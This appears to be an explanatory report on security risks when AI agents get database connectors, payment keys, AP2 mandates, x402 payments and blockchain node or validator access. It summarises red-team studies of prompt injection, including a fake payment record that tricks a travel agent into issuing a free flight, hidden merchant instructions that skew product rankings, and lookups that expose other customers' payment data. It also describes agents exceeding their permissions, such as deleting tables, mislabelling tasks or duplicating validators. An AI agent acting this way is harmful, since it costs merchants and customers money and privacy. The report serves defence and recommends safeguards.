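Attacks succeeded in 90.55% of step-by-step cases and 79.05% of plan-first cases, or 84.8% overall. Planning first made three of the four models more resistant to attack, probably because an agent can compare a new instruction with its plan, but it made little difference for DeepSeek-v3. Some models identified actions that would cause irreversible damage and asked for confirmation, particularly in plan-first mode. They were less cautious about tampering with someone's workspace, for instance by mislabelling unfinished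 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better, but four models are too few to establish this. GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max differ by only 1.4 points in step-by-step mode, which could easily be chance with 500 cases each. GPT-5 also did best in plan-first mode.

The researchers measured these rates without adding filters, warnings around returned data or limits on the tools' permissions, so the results don't show how much Supabase's remedies would help. The paper also reports no success rate for the 100 ordinary requests without an attack, so readers can't tell how well the agents did their normal work or whether the attacks prevented them from finishing it. It doesn't explain how the researchers decided that an attack had succeeded.

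The models are also outdated. GPT-5 is a generation behind OpenAI's current GPT-6 models, which may resist these attacks better, so 84.8% is a poor estimate of what would happen to a company using a new model today. It is better evidence of what happens when a company gives a model powerful tools and relies on the model alone to notice an attack.

### When the connector is at fault

A model that ignores every planted instruction can still connect to a database through a faulty MCP server. Researchers at the internet security company Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and reported serious flaws in three that give access to databases. Under MCP, each developer decides how the server checks its callers and what privileges it has in the database, and the developers of these three servers had made ordinary mistakes.

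The connector for Apache Doris, a database for fast analysis, checked each user's identity and inspected each query. But it didn't check the field containing the database's name, which it placed at the front of the final query. An attacker could put extra SQL commands in that field. The inspection covered only the first part of the query, so it missed what followed.

StarTree's connector for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, accepted network requests without a login. It checked only that a query began with SELECT, the SQL command for reading data. Anyone who could reach the connector could use its credentials to act on the database, even without a language model. OSV's *CVE-2026-49257* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, calls this a "confused-deputy condition" and gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

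Akamai lists only versions up to 1.1.0 as unsafe, because StarTree added a login option in October 2025. OSV lists all versions up to 3.0.1, because the login remained off by default until version 3.1.0. A company that followed Akamai's list could have upgraded to version 2 and left its database open.

The third flaw was milder. A connector for Alibaba's database service let anyone who could reach it search descriptions of the database's tables without logging in, which can help an attacker decide what to steal. Alibaba told Akamai in November 2025 that it would not fix this. OSV's *CVE-2026-9680* (2026), which Alibaba submitted in July 2026, rates the flaw's severity at 5.8.

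Flaws of this kind can also undermine read-only access, depending on where the restriction is enforced. Anthropic's sample MCP server for PostgreSQL used to run each query inside a read-only transaction, a group of operations in which the database refuses any change. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that the server accepted several commands in one query, so the first could close the transaction and the next could delete every table.

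A researcher had reported the problem in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Anthropic corrected the source code and archived the project in May 2025, but the packaged version stayed unpatched. In August 2025, developers were still downloading it about 21,000 times a week.

Between 5 August and 9 September 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, disclosed similar failures in its own connectors. AWS's *CVE-2026-18954* (2026) describes a connector for its DocumentDB service that allowed some writes in read-only mode. Its PostgreSQL connector had two flaws that an attacker could exploit by planting SQL in content the server would process. *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) let an attacker change data. *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) let an attacker run commands on the computer hosting the database, if the customer managed that computer.

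AWS's bulletin on a flaw in its MySQL connector, *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), calls read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard" and tells users that the effective boundary is the permissions of the database account. Supabase's read-only mode blocks writes more reliably because it runs queries through a PostgreSQL user that has no right to write. The database will refuse the change even if a clever query gets past a connector's text check. Datadog recommends a restricted account for the same reason, but adds that it wouldn't have prevented every abuse of Anthropic's server, since an attacker could still shorten the time limit on a shared connection and make other people's queries fail.

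Many connectors' setup instructions recommend a highly privileged account instead of a restricted one. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases and compared the privileges requested in each server's setup instructions with the operations in its code. For 81.5% of the servers, the instructions requested a more powerful class of access than the code appeared to use. The instructions for 47 servers requested root, superuser or all privileges, although the code for 31 of those contained only commands to read and insert rows. One server's instructions recommended a superuser account to read three tables of metadata.

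The comparison may overstate the excess for connectors that run whatever query the model writes, because their code doesn't show every operation they might need. The researchers also found passwords or complete connection details in the code of 46 servers, where anyone who downloaded it could read them.

Ma and colleagues then showed what the extra privileges allow. They set up a connector meant only for producing reports, gave it an administrator's credential and planted text that led the agent to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database accepted the command because it could verify the account but had no record that the connector was meant only for reports.

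Their remedy, also called MAP, runs in the operating system of the machine that hosts both the connector and the database. An administrator gives each connector a maximum access level of reading, writing or full administration. MAP checks the first keyword of each outgoing query and blocks any query above that level, even if the credential permits it. In tests it blocked the deletion and added an average of 28 millionths of a second to each query.

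Checking only a query's first keyword is quick but risky, as Akamai's findings on Doris and Pinot show. MAP also doesn't limit which tables a connector may read. With a read-only ceiling, MAP would have stopped Cursor's agent from posting the stolen tokens in the support ticket, but not from fetching them, which took only a SELECT.

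## Payment processors and agents that spend money

Pellworth's agent uses the shop's payment processor key to refund customers. Some of those customers may have their own agents, which shop for them and pay with their cards. Meta told investors in October that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent and that purchases averaged over $200 (Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I’m an Agent*).

An agent that misuses a merchant's key puts the merchant's money and customer records at risk, while a shopping agent mostly risks its user's money. How much the victim can recover depends largely on how the money moved.

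### Refunds, disputes and chargebacks

An agent with a full processor key can issue charges and refunds and read payment records. On some accounts it can also make payouts, which are transfers from the merchant's balance to a bank account. Refunds usually go back to the card that paid, so a thief who wants to get cash through refunds has to buy something first. An agent could also refund every recent order by mistake. A key restricted to fewer operations would limit what the agent can do.

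A shopping agent can buy the wrong item, pay too much, buy the same thing twice or pay a fraudster. If it paid by card, the user can ask the merchant for a refund or dispute the payment with the bank that issued the card. The bank may then order a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant. Merchants have no equivalent way to reverse a refund.

| Misuse | Who loses money or privacy | How to reverse it |
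|---|---|---|
| Merchant's agent refunds the wrong order | Merchant | Cancel the refund before the processor sends it, or ask the customer to pay again |
| Merchant's agent wrongly charges a saved card | Customer, at first | Refund or chargeback |
| Merchant's agent sends a payout to the wrong account | Merchant | Ask the banks to recall it, if the money is still there |
| Merchant's agent leaks payment records | Customers | Impossible |
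| Shopping agent buys the wrong item by card | User | Cancel or return it; a dispute may fail |
| Shopping agent pays by card and the seller never delivers | User, at first | Chargeback |
| Shopping agent pays in digital currency | User | Ask the recipient for a refund |

The outcome of a dispute over an agent's purchase is uncertain because the user gave the agent permission to buy something, and the bank can't easily find out what that permission covered. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange this information. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework for sharing it.

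### A free flight from a fake payment record

A merchant's agent can also lose money by giving goods away. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes an attack by Akamai on Varda, a fictional travel agent. Varda can book and cancel flights, take and refund payments, and send email. Its instructions forbid confirming a booking without a successful payment on record.

Amit questioned Varda until he could reconstruct this rule and list its tools. He then made a legitimate test booking to learn what a payment record looked like. After finding a flight for $602.24, he typed a fake payment record for that amount into the chat, followed by a fake message in which Varda appeared to accept it. When he asked for the ticket, Varda found the record in the conversation and called the booking tool. The flight server required a transaction number but accepted the invented one without looking it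 up in the payment database.

The rule was sensible, but Varda checked it against a conversation that the customer could write in. Amit recommends that the flight server check the transaction number itself, and that a person confirm high-value actions outside the agent's control. Similarly, Pellworth could use ordinary code to check that the customer paid for the order and that the warehouse has received the returned camera before a refund request reaches the processor.

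Varda may issue a refund only after confirming a cancellation, but an attacker could try to fake the cancellation record too. A payment server that checked its own ledger would still refuse to refund a payment that never happened. Amit notes that the planted text could also come from a web page that Varda reads while planning a trip. The victim could then be another customer, because Varda's other tools let it read stored profiles and send email, which completes the lethal trifecta.

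Amit does not name the model or give a success rate, and Akamai sells a firewall that it says detects such attacks, so the example is weak evidence of how often fake records fool agents. But a booking server that accepts any transaction number is faulty even if agents are rarely fooled.

### A purchase under AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to let merchants and payment companies verify what a user has authorised a shopping agent to do. Google announced it in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, is taking over the work of standardising it.

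AP2 relies on mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a Checkout Mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to arrange, or closed, authorising one specific purchase.

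Suppose Dana wants her agent to buy a particular film camera from Pellworth, without asking her again, if the price falls to $200 or less. The agent drafts two open mandates. The open Checkout Mandate names Pellworth as the permitted merchant and lists only that camera, by product number. The open Payment Mandate sets a $200 maximum, names Pellworth as the payee and refers to the Checkout Mandate. Both contain an expiry time and the agent's public key, which lets others verify the agent's signature and prevents a different agent from using the mandates.

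A "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model, shows Dana these terms and signs both mandates with her key once she approves. In some deployments it uses the agent provider's key instead, so the signature shows only that the provider vouches for her consent.

Two days later the price falls to $190. The agent fills a cart, and Pellworth signs a checkout that lists the camera and the total. The agent then creates two closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The closed Checkout Mandate contains Pellworth's signed checkout and a hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the checkout. The closed Payment Mandate contains the same hash, the payee, the exact amount and the card.

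Dana's credential provider, the company that supplies her payment details, verifies the signatures and checks that the closed Payment Mandate is within the limits of the open one. If both checks pass, it issues a payment token. Pellworth checks that the hash matches its latest checkout and that the purchase meets the limits in the open Checkout Mandate. Pellworth's payment processor also checks that the token is for this checkout before processing the payment. Pellworth and the processor then issue signed receipts. These can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves dispute resolution to others.

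If Dana is present for the purchase, she doesn't need open mandates. She reviews the final cart on the trusted surface and approves the closed mandates herself.

These checks protect Dana only if the companies involved use AP2. AP2 works with a shopping standard called the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). According to UCP's documentation, mandates apply only if both the business and the platform support them.

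### Why AP2 treats agents as possible attackers

AP2's designers assume that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" given the current state of agent security, so its *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires developers to treat every agent and language model as a potential attacker. Shopping agents are especially exposed to prompt injection because they have to read product descriptions that sellers write.

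This assumption explains much of AP2's design. The trusted surface can't use a language model, because a manipulated model might show Dana the wrong price. Merchants and payment companies must verify mandates in ordinary code, even if they use agents for other work. If an attacker takes control of Dana's agent, the limits she signed in her two mandates are meant to contain the damage. The worst purchase the agent can make should be the camera she wanted, from Pellworth, for $200.

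### The January 2026 red-team study

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether prompt injection could influence an AP2 purchase before anyone signed it. They built four agents, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash (now an old model), to act as the shopper, merchant, payment processor and credential provider. The task was always to find basketball shoes for outdoor use, with the user present to approve the purchase. They ran ten trials without an attack and ten with each of two attacks, using invented customer data.

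In the "Branded Whisper" attack, a dishonest merchant writes a product description with a hidden instruction to rank that product first. The agent did so in all ten trials, and in six of them its ranking clearly contradicted the user's requirements. In the ten trials without an attack, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first.

In the "Vault Whisper" attack, a dishonest user tries to persuade the agent to retrieve another customer's payment information. The agent exposed another customer's data in two of ten trials and made a partial attempt in three more.

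Both attacks worked without forging a signature, because they influenced the agent before it had a purchase to sign. The study doesn't show how many users would have bought the promoted shoes, because an attack counted as successful if the product came first, and the user still had to approve the cart. Ten trials also give imprecise estimates. Two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 51%.

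### A valid signature on an unwanted purchase

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for one camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its pricing tool returns that range without naming a payee. The shopping agent copies the range into the open Payment Mandate and sets no limit on who can receive the money.

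Another agent is supposed to catch such discrepancies, but a faulty update to its instructions lets it accept any that the context seems to justify. The trusted surface presents the $80 maximum as headroom for a $50 purchase, and the user approves it. The merchant then charges $80 for the camera. All the signatures are valid and the price is within the signed limit, but the user asked to spend no more than $50.

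This attack depends on several failures happening together. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public AP2 deployment was available, so the example shows that the attack is possible but not how common it is. They recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, state clearly when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee, and reject any maximum above the user's own limit.

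### Which attacks the current rules stop

The January study used AP2's original design. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested version 0.2 in September, using malicious text from merchants for both kinds of attack.

The researchers found that Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present sets no limits in its mandates. The software reports no violations when the list of limits is empty, so the user has to notice any problem in the cart, but the cart doesn't show better products that the agent ranked lower. With the sample's default model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Branded Whisper attacks corrupted the signed cart in 56% of 50 trials. They had rewritten the attacks twice to make them more effective, and the first version succeeded in 14% of trials.

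The sample agent for purchases without the user present does limit payees and amounts. Louck and colleagues applied those limits to attacks that had already succeeded against a set of 27 models.

| Result of the attack | Successful attacks | Effect of AP2's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Payment goes to the attacker | 634 | Payee limit blocks all |
| Price rises from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | Amount limit at the requested price blocks all |
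| Cart contains an extra item at the same total | 597 | Amount limit allows all |
| Agent chooses a more expensive product | 567 | Tight amount limit blocks all, but a generous one allows them |

AP2's line-item limit, which this test did not include, should block many of the remaining attacks. It requires every item in the cart to match an approved product and quantity, so an unexpected extra or substitute would fail. Dana can use it because she knows exactly which camera she wants. It may not protect someone who asks for good basketball shoes, because the agent chooses the shoes and may read a manipulated description before it lists the approved products.

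Mandates don't prevent Vault Whisper, because the agent looks up payment methods before there is a cart. AP2 makes the credential provider responsible for checking that an agent is allowed to use a payment credential. But the sample's lookup accepts any email address the agent supplies, and it exposed another user's payment details in 45 of 50 trials. These were card references, such as the last four digits, not full card numbers. A provider could prevent this by restricting each lookup to the logged-in user's account. Google accepted the researchers' report as a moderate-severity bug and was working on it when they wrote their paper.

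Louck and colleagues also tested product descriptions that make false claims but give no instructions. A merchant might claim, for example, that the cheaper of two suitable products has been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. This led Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to recommend the more expensive product in 73.3% of trials, GPT-5.5 in 41.1% and Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. Opus 5 often asked the merchant to confirm the claim or suggested another product, so models can learn to resist this attack.

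The resulting cart lists a real product at its advertised price, so checking signatures and hashes won't reveal a problem. Louck and colleagues propose asking the user for confirmation if the agent chooses something more expensive than the cheapest suitable product and the user hasn't set a budget. This check caught all 68 successful attacks they examined, which was inevitable because each one promoted a more expensive product. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases; the other eight had a stated budget.

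### Small payments through x402

Agents may also need to buy small amounts of data or computing from web services. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase published x402, a protocol for these purchases. According to Spark's *x402*, Coinbase had reported 165 million transactions by April 2026, worth about $50 million in total, or roughly 30 cents each.

The protocol is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's standards reserved in 1997. When an agent requests a paid resource, the server replies with this code, the price, the currencies it accepts and a payment address. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer stablecoins, then resends the request with the authorisation attached. Stablecoins are digital currencies whose issuers tie their value to an ordinary currency such as the dollar.

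The server usually uses a paid or free third party, called a facilitator, to verify the authorisation and submit the transfer to a blockchain. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the client needs only a crypto wallet, with no account or login. No card issuer is involved, so the agent's owner can't request a chargeback.

A badly timed error can cause an agent to pay repeatedly. In Vitwit's documentation, the server settles the payment before returning the content, so if the connection fails between those steps, the agent has paid but received nothing. Dodo Payments' *What Is the x402 Protocol?* describes a safer order, in which the server verifies the payment, does the work and then settles. The reply can still get lost after settlement. The server uses code 402 both for a request without payment and for a failed payment, so an agent that reads only the code may respond to either by paying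 again.

Suppose Pellworth's agent uses an online price guide that charges 50 cents per lookup. One night, the guide's server accepts payments but returns no prices. The agent retries after each failure and signs a new payment every ten seconds, spending $180 an hour. By the time an employee notices eight hours later, the agent has made 2,880 payments and spent $1,440.

A limit of $1 per payment would not help, because each payment is only 50 cents. A total budget of $5 would block the eleventh payment, less than two minutes after the first, but Pellworth would still lose $5. The agent could avoid most of that loss by resending its original authorisation instead of signing a new one. In x402's usual method for Ethereum-type blockchains, each authorisation contains a one-time number that prevents anyone from using it twice.

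AP2 can also work with x402 payments, and its open Payment Mandate can include a total budget. AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires whoever checks the budget to keep a running total and reject any payment that would exceed it. But if an agent has spent $4.50 of a $5 budget and submits two 50-cent payments at the same time, a system that checks both before updating the total will approve both, bringing the total to $5.50.

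Developers can also get the units wrong. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents, but its example of a total budget appears to be in dollars. Someone who enters a $1,000 budget as 100,000 cents could therefore authorise $100,000.

Unless an open mandate allows repeated payments, AP2 also requires an agent to wait for a receipt rejecting its previous attempt before reusing the mandate. If a reply gets lost, the agent should wait instead of paying again. But AP2 relies on the part of the agent that uses a language model to follow this rule, even though it also treats that part as a potential attacker. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. A budget is more reliable if the payment provider enforces it or the wallet has spending rules that the agent can't change.

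## What access to a blockchain node exposes

Some of Pellworth's customers pay in digital currency. No bank or card processor confirms those payments, so the agent looks for them on the blockchain by querying a node. Each node keeps its own copy of the ledger, checks each new block of transactions against the network's rules and exchanges data with other nodes. Programs reach a node through its RPC (remote procedure call) endpoint, the address where it accepts requests to read data, send transactions or change its settings.

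Intruders who control a node can switch it off, run up its bills, use any private keys stored on it, or send false data to programs that rely on it. Control of the node alone doesn't let them move money recorded on the chain, because moving funds from an address takes a transaction signed with that address's private key. If they edited the node's copy of the ledger to give themselves Pellworth's balance, every other node would still have the original and would reject their attempts to spend it.

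### Requests sorted by risk

| Request | Ethereum example | What misuse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | `eth_getBalance`, `eth_call` | Use up a paid allowance |
| Broadcast a signed transaction | `eth_sendRawTransaction` | Publish a transaction that someone has already signed, without altering it |
| Sign with a key held on the node | `eth_sendTransaction` | Spend whatever that key controls |
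| Administer the node | `admin_removePeer`, `admin_startHTTP` | Cut the node off from others, or open it to strangers |

The two sending methods have similar names but very different risks. `eth_sendRawTransaction` submits a transaction that a wallet has signed elsewhere, while `eth_sendTransaction` submits an unsigned one for the node to sign with a stored key.

Developers of Ethereum software have been moving keys off nodes. Geth, a widely used node program, has dropped its `personal` group of methods and the option to unlock a stored key at startup (Swende, 2024, *Geth v1.14.12*). go-ethereum's *ns_personal deprecation notes* recommend a separate signing program, Clef, which approves or denies each action. Older nodes may still hold keys, and the documentation for Reth, another node program, warns that the `eth` group of methods can access accounts stored on the node. That group also contains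 the methods for reading data and broadcasting transactions, so an operator who can only allow or block whole groups can't permit balance checks while blocking payments.

Geth accepts no web requests by default. If an operator enables them, the default settings let only programs on the same machine reach the endpoint and expose only the `eth`, `net` and `web3` method groups, according to go-ethereum's *JSON-RPC Server*. Besu's *JSON-RPC* lists the same three groups as its defaults. Caution is warranted because bots continually scan the internet for open Ethereum nodes to attack.

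These defaults offer little protection from an agent running on the node's own machine. By default, Geth opens a local connection that gives access to every group of methods. An agent with a command line and permission to open the connection's file can administer the node without an API key. go-ethereum's *admin Namespace* describes `admin_startHTTP`, which takes a network address and a list of method groups and starts an HTTP server. An agent trying to fix a failed connection could therefore expose the administrative methods to other machines with one call.

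Few agents need a blockchain node for more than reading data and broadcasting transactions. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) classifies blockchain agents by autonomy, from conversational agents that only read data to goal-directed agents that plan and send transactions. Even goal-directed agents don't need the node to sign transactions if a separate wallet does it.

### Agents that manage hosted nodes

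Many companies rent nodes instead of running their own. Chainstack, which rents out nodes, launched an MCP server in April 2026 that lets agents manage a customer's nodes. The server started with 15 tools, according to Chainstack (2026), and had 23 by November.

Without a key, an agent can use five tools to search the documentation, fetch a page, check for outages, look up prices and send the company a message. The other 18 require a platform key, although Chainstack shows the model all 23 either way and returns an error if the key is missing. Seven of the 18 only read account information. Ten create, change or delete projects, nodes and access rules, and one requests test currency. Chainstack's *MCP for Web3 builders* describes MCP as letting models perform "safe, read-only operations", but the same page lists a tool for deleting nodes.

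The platform key allows more than Pellworth's existing node key, which can only query the chain and submit signed transactions. Chainstack's *Platform API getting started* describes creating a platform key by typing a name and copying the result, with no step for choosing permissions. An agent that only needs to list nodes would apparently get a key that can delete them. Google Cloud's *Permissions and roles* lists separate viewer and administrator roles for its hosted nodes.

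A thief with the platform key could delete every node and project, and Chainstack says these deletions are irreversible. This is less serious than losing a customer database, because the ledger is public and a replacement node of the standard type deploys instantly. Pellworth would still have to find every program that used the old endpoint and switch it to the new one.

The thief could also lock Pellworth out by activating a rule that admits only one internet address. All other callers would start getting errors within about ten seconds. An agent asked to secure a node could cause a similar lockout by accident if it activates a rule meant for browser apps, because the node will then reject every server and script. Chainstack instructs the agent to confirm first that the user has listed every machine that calls the node, since the agent has no way to check. The rules don't apply to the management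 tools, so the owner can undo a lockout.

A thief can also run up the customer's fees. Standard nodes accept requests from any internet address unless the customer adds access rules, so a thief who looks up the endpoint can use it from anywhere. Chainstack's Growth plan costs $49 a month for 20 million request units and $15 for each further million. If the plan's rate limit allowed it, a thief sending 100 simple requests a second would use 8.64 million units a day, adding about $130 a day to the bill once the allowance ran out. Queries about the chain's older history cost twice as much. The thief couldn't order dedicated nodes, because Chainstack doesn't sell those through the API.

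A stolen platform key would thus cause an outage and perhaps cost Pellworth a few thousand dollars, but the thief could not use it to take funds from Pellworth's wallet. Chainstack's *How AI agents talk to blockchains with MCP and RPC* (2026) confirms that the MCP server holds no private keys and signs nothing.

An agent that can change which node a company uses could also be tricked into connecting the company's programs to a node an attacker runs. Chainstack offers agents a migration guide for finding other providers' endpoints in a customer's code and replacing them with Chainstack's once the user approves. An attacker could plant a false version of such a guide that lists the attacker's endpoints instead.

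### A correct signature on a false premise

Suppose an attacker controls the only node Pellworth's agent consults. The attacker orders a $1,900 camera, makes the node report a payment that never happened, and then cancels the order. The agent sees a paid order and a valid cancellation, so it signs a $1,900 refund from the company's wallet. The signature is valid, so the blockchain processes the refund normally. A node that reports false prices could similarly lead an agent to accept a bad exchange rate.

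More queries don't help if they all go to the same source. The Chainstack walkthrough describes an agent that keeps a company's USDC, a dollar-backed stablecoin, on three blockchains. If the balance on any chain falls below $50,000, the agent tops it up from the chain with the most to spare, moving at most $200,000 at a time. In the example, it finds $42,100 on Ethereum and $187,500 on Base, and moves $10,000 from Base to Ethereum. Such agents typically make three to seven RPC calls (requests to a node) per reasoning step, because the model tends to check balances, permissions and fees, then simulate the transfer before sending it. In the walkthrough, one provider answers all of those calls, and its node also runs the simulation.

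An agent can get wrong data even without an attacker. The walkthrough's first code sample is meant to fetch the Ethereum and Base balances together, but it sends the same Ethereum query twice to a single endpoint. An agent built on that sample would read Ethereum's $42,100 as the balance on Base too. The next sample queries each chain separately and avoids the error.

### The KelpDAO theft

On 18 April 2026, attackers used falsified node data to steal 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, from a bridge run by KelpDAO. rsETH is a token backed by staked ether. A bridge releases tokens on one blockchain after a matching event on another. Blockchains can't read each other directly, so a verifier service watches for the event through RPC nodes and signs a statement for the chain that releases the tokens. KelpDAO's bridge relied on a single verifier, run by LayerZero Labs.

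LayerZero Labs (2026) traced the theft to 6 March, when an attacker tricked one of its developers into downloading malicious code. The code stole session keys, which prove that a user has already logged in, so the attacker could enter the company's cloud account despite its multi-factor login. Between 16 and 18 April, the attacker altered the software running on two of LayerZero's own nodes. The nodes then sent false data to the verifier but correct data to the company's monitoring tools.

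The verifier also used outside nodes. At 16:30 UTC on 18 April, the attacker flooded them with traffic, and the verifier's failover system switched to using only the two altered nodes. At 17:35 the bridge released the tokens.

The verifier used its own signing keys, which the attacker never obtained, to sign a statement about an event that hadn't happened. The signature was valid, so it passed the receiving contract's check. The verifier was also supposed to wait until the event was securely recorded on the first chain, but it checked this using the same false data.

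No AI agent was involved in the theft, and the verifier was conventional software. The security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant attributed the attack to North Korea with high confidence. But an AI agent that trusts a single source and signs with its own wallet would have the same weakness. Its model might flag a $292 million transfer but would be less likely to flag a $1,900 camera payment.

LayerZero Labs and KelpDAO disagree about who was responsible for relying on one verifier. LayerZero writes that KelpDAO had previously required two and reduced the number. KelpDAO responds that LayerZero approved the setup, according to the cryptocurrency news site The Defiant. LayerZero had already apologised for letting its verifier act alone on high-value transfers, The Defiant reported in *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack*.

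### Comparing nodes and checking proofs

LayerZero's verifier now requires agreement between several independent RPC sources with different providers, hosting environments and locations. Different locations alone would not have been enough, because the two altered nodes were in different regions and the attacker reached both through one developer's session keys. Certora (2026), a blockchain security firm, recommends running your own hardened nodes and using verifiers from separate organisations with separate infrastructure.

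Pellworth could query three unrelated providers about each payment and act only if at least two give the same answer. The query should name a specific block, since honest nodes can be a block or two apart and may disagree about the latest balance. If two providers are down, the software should wait. LayerZero's failover kept using the remaining sources, so the attacker could choose the verifier's sources by disabling the others. The runtime's ordinary code should compare the answers, so that a planted instruction can't make the model skip the check.

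Tripling an agent's blockchain interactions costs little. Chainstack estimates that its example agent would make about 2,880 a day if it ran every five minutes. Three times that is roughly 260,000 a month, a small fraction of the 20 million units in Chainstack's Growth plan.

Software can also check some answers mathematically. Each Ethereum block header contains a state root, a hash that summarises every account at that point. The method `eth_getProof` returns a balance along with the hashes that connect it to the state root. Pellworth's software can recompute those hashes, and if the node has changed the balance, the result won't match the state root.

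A dishonest node could also supply a false header, so the software needs a header it can trust. A program called a light client gets one by checking the signatures of a rotating committee of 512 Ethereum validators. A node can still refuse to answer, and a proof that a contract recorded a certain price doesn't show that the price was fair.

Some systems compress these checks into short proofs called SNARKs. On 6 December 2026, Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso warned on the Ethereum Foundation blog that BN254, an elliptic curve used by SNARK systems on Ethereum and other networks, "should now be treated as insecure". Ethereum's main network is not at risk, but a company that relies on SNARKs to check node data should find out which curve those SNARKs use.

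### Validator keys and slashing

Ethereum pays validators to propose blocks and vote on them. Each validator deposits at least 32 ether (ETH) as a stake and signs its messages with a key that has to stay online. The key can't be used to withdraw the stake, but misusing it can destroy some or all of the deposited ETH.

If a validator signs contradictory messages, the network slashes it, which means burning part of its stake and removing it as a validator. *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a guide on ethereum.org, lists three offences: proposing two different blocks for the same time slot, voting for two candidates for the same block, and casting a vote that "surrounds" an earlier one, which amounts to changing history.

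A slashed validator pays three penalties. It immediately loses 1/4,096 of its stake. It then spends 36 days leaving the network, and during that time it pays the same penalties as a validator that misses every vote. On day 18 it pays a correlation penalty, which depends on how much other stake the network has slashed at around the same time:

correlation penalty = validator's stake × 3 × (total stake slashed ÷ total stake on the network)

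The penalty can't exceed the validator's full stake, and it reaches that limit once the network has slashed a third of all staked ether.

This table shows the approximate cost in ETH when only one validator is slashed.

| Penalty | 32 ETH validator | 2,048 ETH validator |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.008 | 0.5 |
| Missed votes over 36 days | 0.057 | 3.6 |
| Correlation | 0.0001 | 0.37 |

The figures for the larger validator's immediate and correlation penalties come from Chorus One's *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade*, which assumes 1,069,029 active validators. eth2book's *Part 2* puts the missed-vote penalties at up to 0.083 ETH with 500,000 validators. This maximum falls as the network grows, to about 0.057 ETH at Chorus One's count. The introduction to the ethereum.org guide still gives an initial loss of up to 1 ETH, but the guide's section on slashing replaces that older figure. The next Ethereum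 upgrade, Glamsterdam, was still on test networks in early December 2026.

Accidental offences of this kind usually result from running the same key on two machines. On 10 September 2025, the network slashed 39 validators belonging to the infrastructure company Ankr after a human error that did not involve an AI agent. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) reports that a maintenance mistake had started a second copy of the validators outside their usual system. Ankr shut down the affected operators 28 minutes after SSV Labs detected the slashing, too late to prevent the penalties. If each validator held 32 ETH, the formulas above give a total loss of about 2.6 ETH.

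A validator's backup machine can cause problems even on a blockchain without slashing. Helius' *Bringing slashing to Solana* describes a September 2022 Solana outage that began when a validator's main and backup machines ran at the same time and produced conflicting blocks. Solana's developers have since fixed the fault.

Agents can already get tools for this work. A listing in the MCP server directory Vinkius describes a tool for the hosting company Allnodes that can create and remove validators, stake and unstake currency, and add server login keys.

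Moving a validator safely means stopping the old machine, confirming that it has stopped, copying its record of signed messages to the new machine and only then starting the new one. Confirming the stop is the hard part for an agent, because if the stop command times out, the old machine may be off or still signing behind a broken connection. Starting a second copy after a timeout is sensible for a website, and an agent that has learned to restore service quickly may do the same with a validator.

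Waiting costs much less than being slashed. At the rates in the table, a 32 ETH validator that goes offline pays about 0.0016 ETH a day in penalties and misses its usual rewards. One slashing costs about as much as 41 days of those penalties and also forces the validator to leave the network. An agent that can't confirm that the old machine has stopped should leave the validator offline and call a person.

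Large operators can lose a larger share of their stake from a repeated mistake, because the correlation penalty grows with the amount slashed. An operator with 3% of all staked ether would lose 9% of its stake to that penalty alone if it duplicated every validator at once. Chorus One considers it highly unlikely that an operator with 64 nodes would misconfigure all of them. That is reasonable if people set up each node separately, but an agent could apply the same faulty procedure to all 64 within minutes.

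## Wallets and agents that can sign transactions

Pellworth pays its overseas suppliers from a cryptocurrency wallet, and its agent has the wallet's private key. Pellworth can call its payment processor if the agent refunds the wrong card, but there is usually nobody to call if it sends cryptocurrency to the wrong address. Safeguards therefore have to apply before the agent signs the payment.

### What a signature proves

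A private key is a very large random number. Wallet software uses it to calculate a public key, and from that an address, which works like an account number. Reversing the calculation is practically impossible, so an owner can publish the address without revealing the key.

To pay a supplier, the software writes a transaction with the recipient's address, the amount and a sequence number, then signs it with the private key. Any node can verify that someone with the key signed this exact transaction, but not who used the key or why. Changing the amount would make the signature invalid, and the sequence number stops anyone from submitting the same payment twice.

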